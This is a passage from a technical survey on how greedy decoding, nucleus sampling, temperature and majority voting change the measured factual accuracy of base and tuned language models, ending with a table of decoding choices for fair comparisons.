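| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Nucleus sampling raised the error rate by 12 to 15 percentage points at each of these sizes. One randomly sampled token can turn "born in 1961" into "born in 1962", even though the rest of the sentence may be right. In the largest model, the share of continuations that Wikipedia supported fell from 31.9% with greedy decoding to 11.8% with nucleus sampling.

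But greedy decoding often made the models repeat themselves. Some of its advantage may come from this, because a model that repeats a sentence makes no new claims that could be false. Lee and colleagues tried a compromise in which the value of p shrinks in the course of each sentence:

p_t = max{ω, p · λ^(t−1)}

Here t is the position in the sentence, λ sets how fast p shrinks, and ω is the lower limit on p. The reasoning is that almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but only a few endings will make it true. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with p and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the share of unsupported names fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, close to the greedy figure, while repetition was 7.1%. A base model can therefore produce long text with fewer errors than under ordinary nucleus sampling and less repetition than under greedy decoding.

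Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, found the same trade-off in lists. They asked Pythia-12B, a base model, for 25 answers to each of 95 questions that had at most 15 right answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. As they raised the temperature, the model repeated itself less, made up more answers and gave fewer correct ones. They explain the loss with an example in which the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51. Greedy decoding always takes that token, but sampling at T = 1 misses it almost half the time. They saw the same trend with nucleus sampling.

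In a comparison of base and tuned versions under greedy decoding, the tuned versions generally repeated themselves less and made up more answers. The tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception, since it often stopped early or changed the subject and so gave fewer answers of every kind. Greedy decoding can therefore leave a base model repeating itself while its tuned version goes on to make new claims. If the score ignores repeated answers, this difference in repetition will look like a difference in truthfulness.

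In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) tested five tuned models on short answers at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. They gave the models two solved examples, limited answers to five tokens and drew ten answers per question at each temperature. Every model became less accurate as the temperature rose. Two small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some tests, while GPT-4o-mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost less.

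These losses look larger than they would on an ordinary test. Fastowski and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly at T = 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. This excluded questions where the most probable answer is wrong but sampling sometimes produces the right one, like question 2 for the tuned model above. Their results still show that the near-constant answers in *Llama 2* are not a general rule. *Llama 2* used only a few prompts, including very easy ones, on which a model is likely to be confident at any temperature.

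Very little evidence comes from matched pairs. Lee and colleagues tested only base models, while Fastowski and colleagues and La Rosa tested only tuned ones. Ivgi and colleagues report the same effect of temperature in several other models, but their discussion doesn't separate base from tuned versions. Yue and colleagues tested both members of each pair, but not on facts. The evidence lacks a curve of factual accuracy against temperature for each member of several matched pairs. The idea that base models lose more right answers to sampling than tuned models do therefore rests on the difference in sharpness, not on a direct measurement.

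### Voting over several samples

A program can also draw many answers and keep the most frequent one. With enough samples, this *majority vote* picks the answer with the highest total probability, so it removes most of the randomness of sampling. In the two-question example, voting would eventually give the base model 100% and the tuned model 50%, as greedy decoding does. It may need many samples when two answers are close in probability. On question 2, the base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and a wrong answer 0.35, so a vote over 64 samples would be right only about two times in three.

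Voting can do better than greedy decoding when the right answer has several wordings. Kadavath and colleagues mention "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" as two forms of one answer. Suppose a model gives "John Adams" a probability of 0.35, "Washington" 0.25, "George Washington" 0.25 and "President Washington" 0.15. Greedy decoding starts with "John" and gets the question wrong. The three forms of the right answer total 0.65, so if a program merges them, a vote over 64 samples would be right about 99% of the time.

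Greedy decoding can also fail because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose the right answer is "Thomas Jefferson", with a probability of 0.40, and three wrong answers starting with "John" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. "John" is the most probable first token, at 0.45, so greedy decoding gives an answer with a probability of only 0.20, while a vote would choose Jefferson.

Khalil and Mourad adapted voting to numbers. For each sampled number, their program counts the samples within 5% of it, the same margin their scorer allows. It then returns the median of the largest such group. For example, ten samples for the area of Lake Constance might be 473 three times, and 530, 536, 538, 539, 541, 63 and 1,200 once each. The most frequent number is 473, but the largest group is the five samples between 530 and 541. The program returns their median, 538, which counts as correct because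 it is within 5% of the reference value, 536.

For lists, the threshold for keeping an answer depends on the relation. A city of death, for example, has to appear in at least 40% of 128 samples. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, so each answer appears in fewer of them. Khalil and Mourad refit the thresholds after changing the temperature, and temperatures between 0.3 and 1.3 then gave nearly the same results. Only very low temperatures made the results much worse, because the 64 samples became almost identical and left few distinct answers to vote on. Khalil and Mourad report this range for their system as a whole, not separately for base and tuned models.

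The system's official score was 0.622 with 8 samples per item, 0.629 with 24 and 0.660 with 64. The move to 64 samples also included a new prompt format for companies, so the extra samples do not account for the whole increase. The gain from 8 to 24 samples, where the researchers mention no such change, was equivalent to three or four of the 475 items. Going from 64 to 128 samples did not help with numbers, but the company lists worked best with 256.

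Voting adds little when samples all agree, so it probably helps a tuned model less. When Khalil and Mourad built their separate chat system, they found that giving each sample a different hint produced more useful disagreement than changing the temperature.

### What decoding does to the reported gaps

Temperature probably had little effect on the weights-only comparison by Khalil and Mourad. Both versions of each model ran at 0.7, but the system drew at least 64 answers and refit its thresholds, so the comparison mostly depended on which answers each model gave most often. If each model had given only one answer, that temperature might have put the base models at a disadvantage because their output distributions are flatter. The tuned models may have gained less from voting because their samples were too similar, but Khalil and Mourad describe the total benefit of voting as small, so this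 is unlikely to explain the whole loss in the two Gemma 3 models.

Fadeeva and colleagues scored greedy answers for both versions, so sampling did not affect their mixed results.

Sampling is also unlikely to explain the base models' lead on FACT-BENCH. Base models have flatter output distributions, and if sampling therefore made them miss more right answers than the tuned models, it would have made their lead look smaller. Greedy decoding would have removed this effect, and the gap would then be the difference in how often each model's most probable answer was right.

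The effect of decoding is harder to judge for the biographies in the FLAME study. Sampling adds errors to long text from base models, while greedy decoding may reduce errors partly by making the text repetitive. Changing the decoding method could therefore raise or lower the base model's FActScore. It probably would not remove most of the false claims in Llama-2-Chat's biographies, since that model's factual answers varied so little with temperature. This is only a weak argument, though, because the prompts in *Llama 2* were much easier than writing biographies of obscure people.

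Decoding is a more serious problem in *DeepSeek-V4*, where the tuned models' scores come from answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0. To estimate how much sampling could matter, let g be the share of questions on which the tuned model's most probable answer is right, so that g is its greedy score. On those questions, it gives the right answer an average probability of q. On the others, it gives the right answer an average probability of r. Its sampled accuracy is then

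A = g · q + (1 − g) · r

If q is 0.90 and r is 0.02, greedy decoding would raise the tuned Pro model without thinking from 45.0% to 48.9% on SimpleQA Verified. The base model scored 55.2%, so most of the gap would remain. The tuned Flash model would go from 23.1% to 24.0%, well below the base model's 30.1%. If r stayed at 0.02, greedy decoding would close the gaps only if q were about 0.80 for Pro and 0.72 for Flash.

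Values that low are possible for obscure facts, so sampling could explain much more of the gaps than the first estimate suggests. Sampling can also raise a model's accuracy when (1 − g) · r is larger than g · (1 − q), which is most likely on hard tests, where g is small. DeepSeek has published the weights of these models, so others could measure the effect of sampling by decoding the tuned versions greedily on the same questions.

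### Decoding for a fair test

The right setting depends on what the tester wants to compare.

| Aim | Decoding for both versions | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's best guess on short answers | Greedy | Accuracy, plus any answers that loop or run on |
| The accuracy that users will get | Each model's recommended settings | Average over at least ten samples per question |
| Recall that depends less on wording | At least 64 samples at a moderate temperature, with equivalent answers merged | Accuracy of the majority vote |
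| Accuracy of long answers | Greedy and nucleus sampling | True and false claims, with repeated claims counted once |

A study of short factual answers should use greedy decoding for its main result, because it needs no choice of temperature and compares the answers that the two models rank first. The majority vote is the best check on that result. If the base model wins under greedy decoding but not after a vote, wording or the first token may have caused the difference.

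Testers who sample answers should run both models at several temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and publish each model's accuracy at every temperature. They should also report the entropy of each model's answers, so that readers can compare accuracy at equal entropy. If the test uses a threshold, they should refit it for each model and temperature on questions outside the test.

The tester should also run both versions with the same software. La Rosa cites an experiment by Masoudian and colleagues (2026) in which the scores of three tuned models changed with the program used, even with greedy decoding. If only the tuned model reasons before answering, the tester should report how many of its responses hit the length limit, because a response that never reaches an answer doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.
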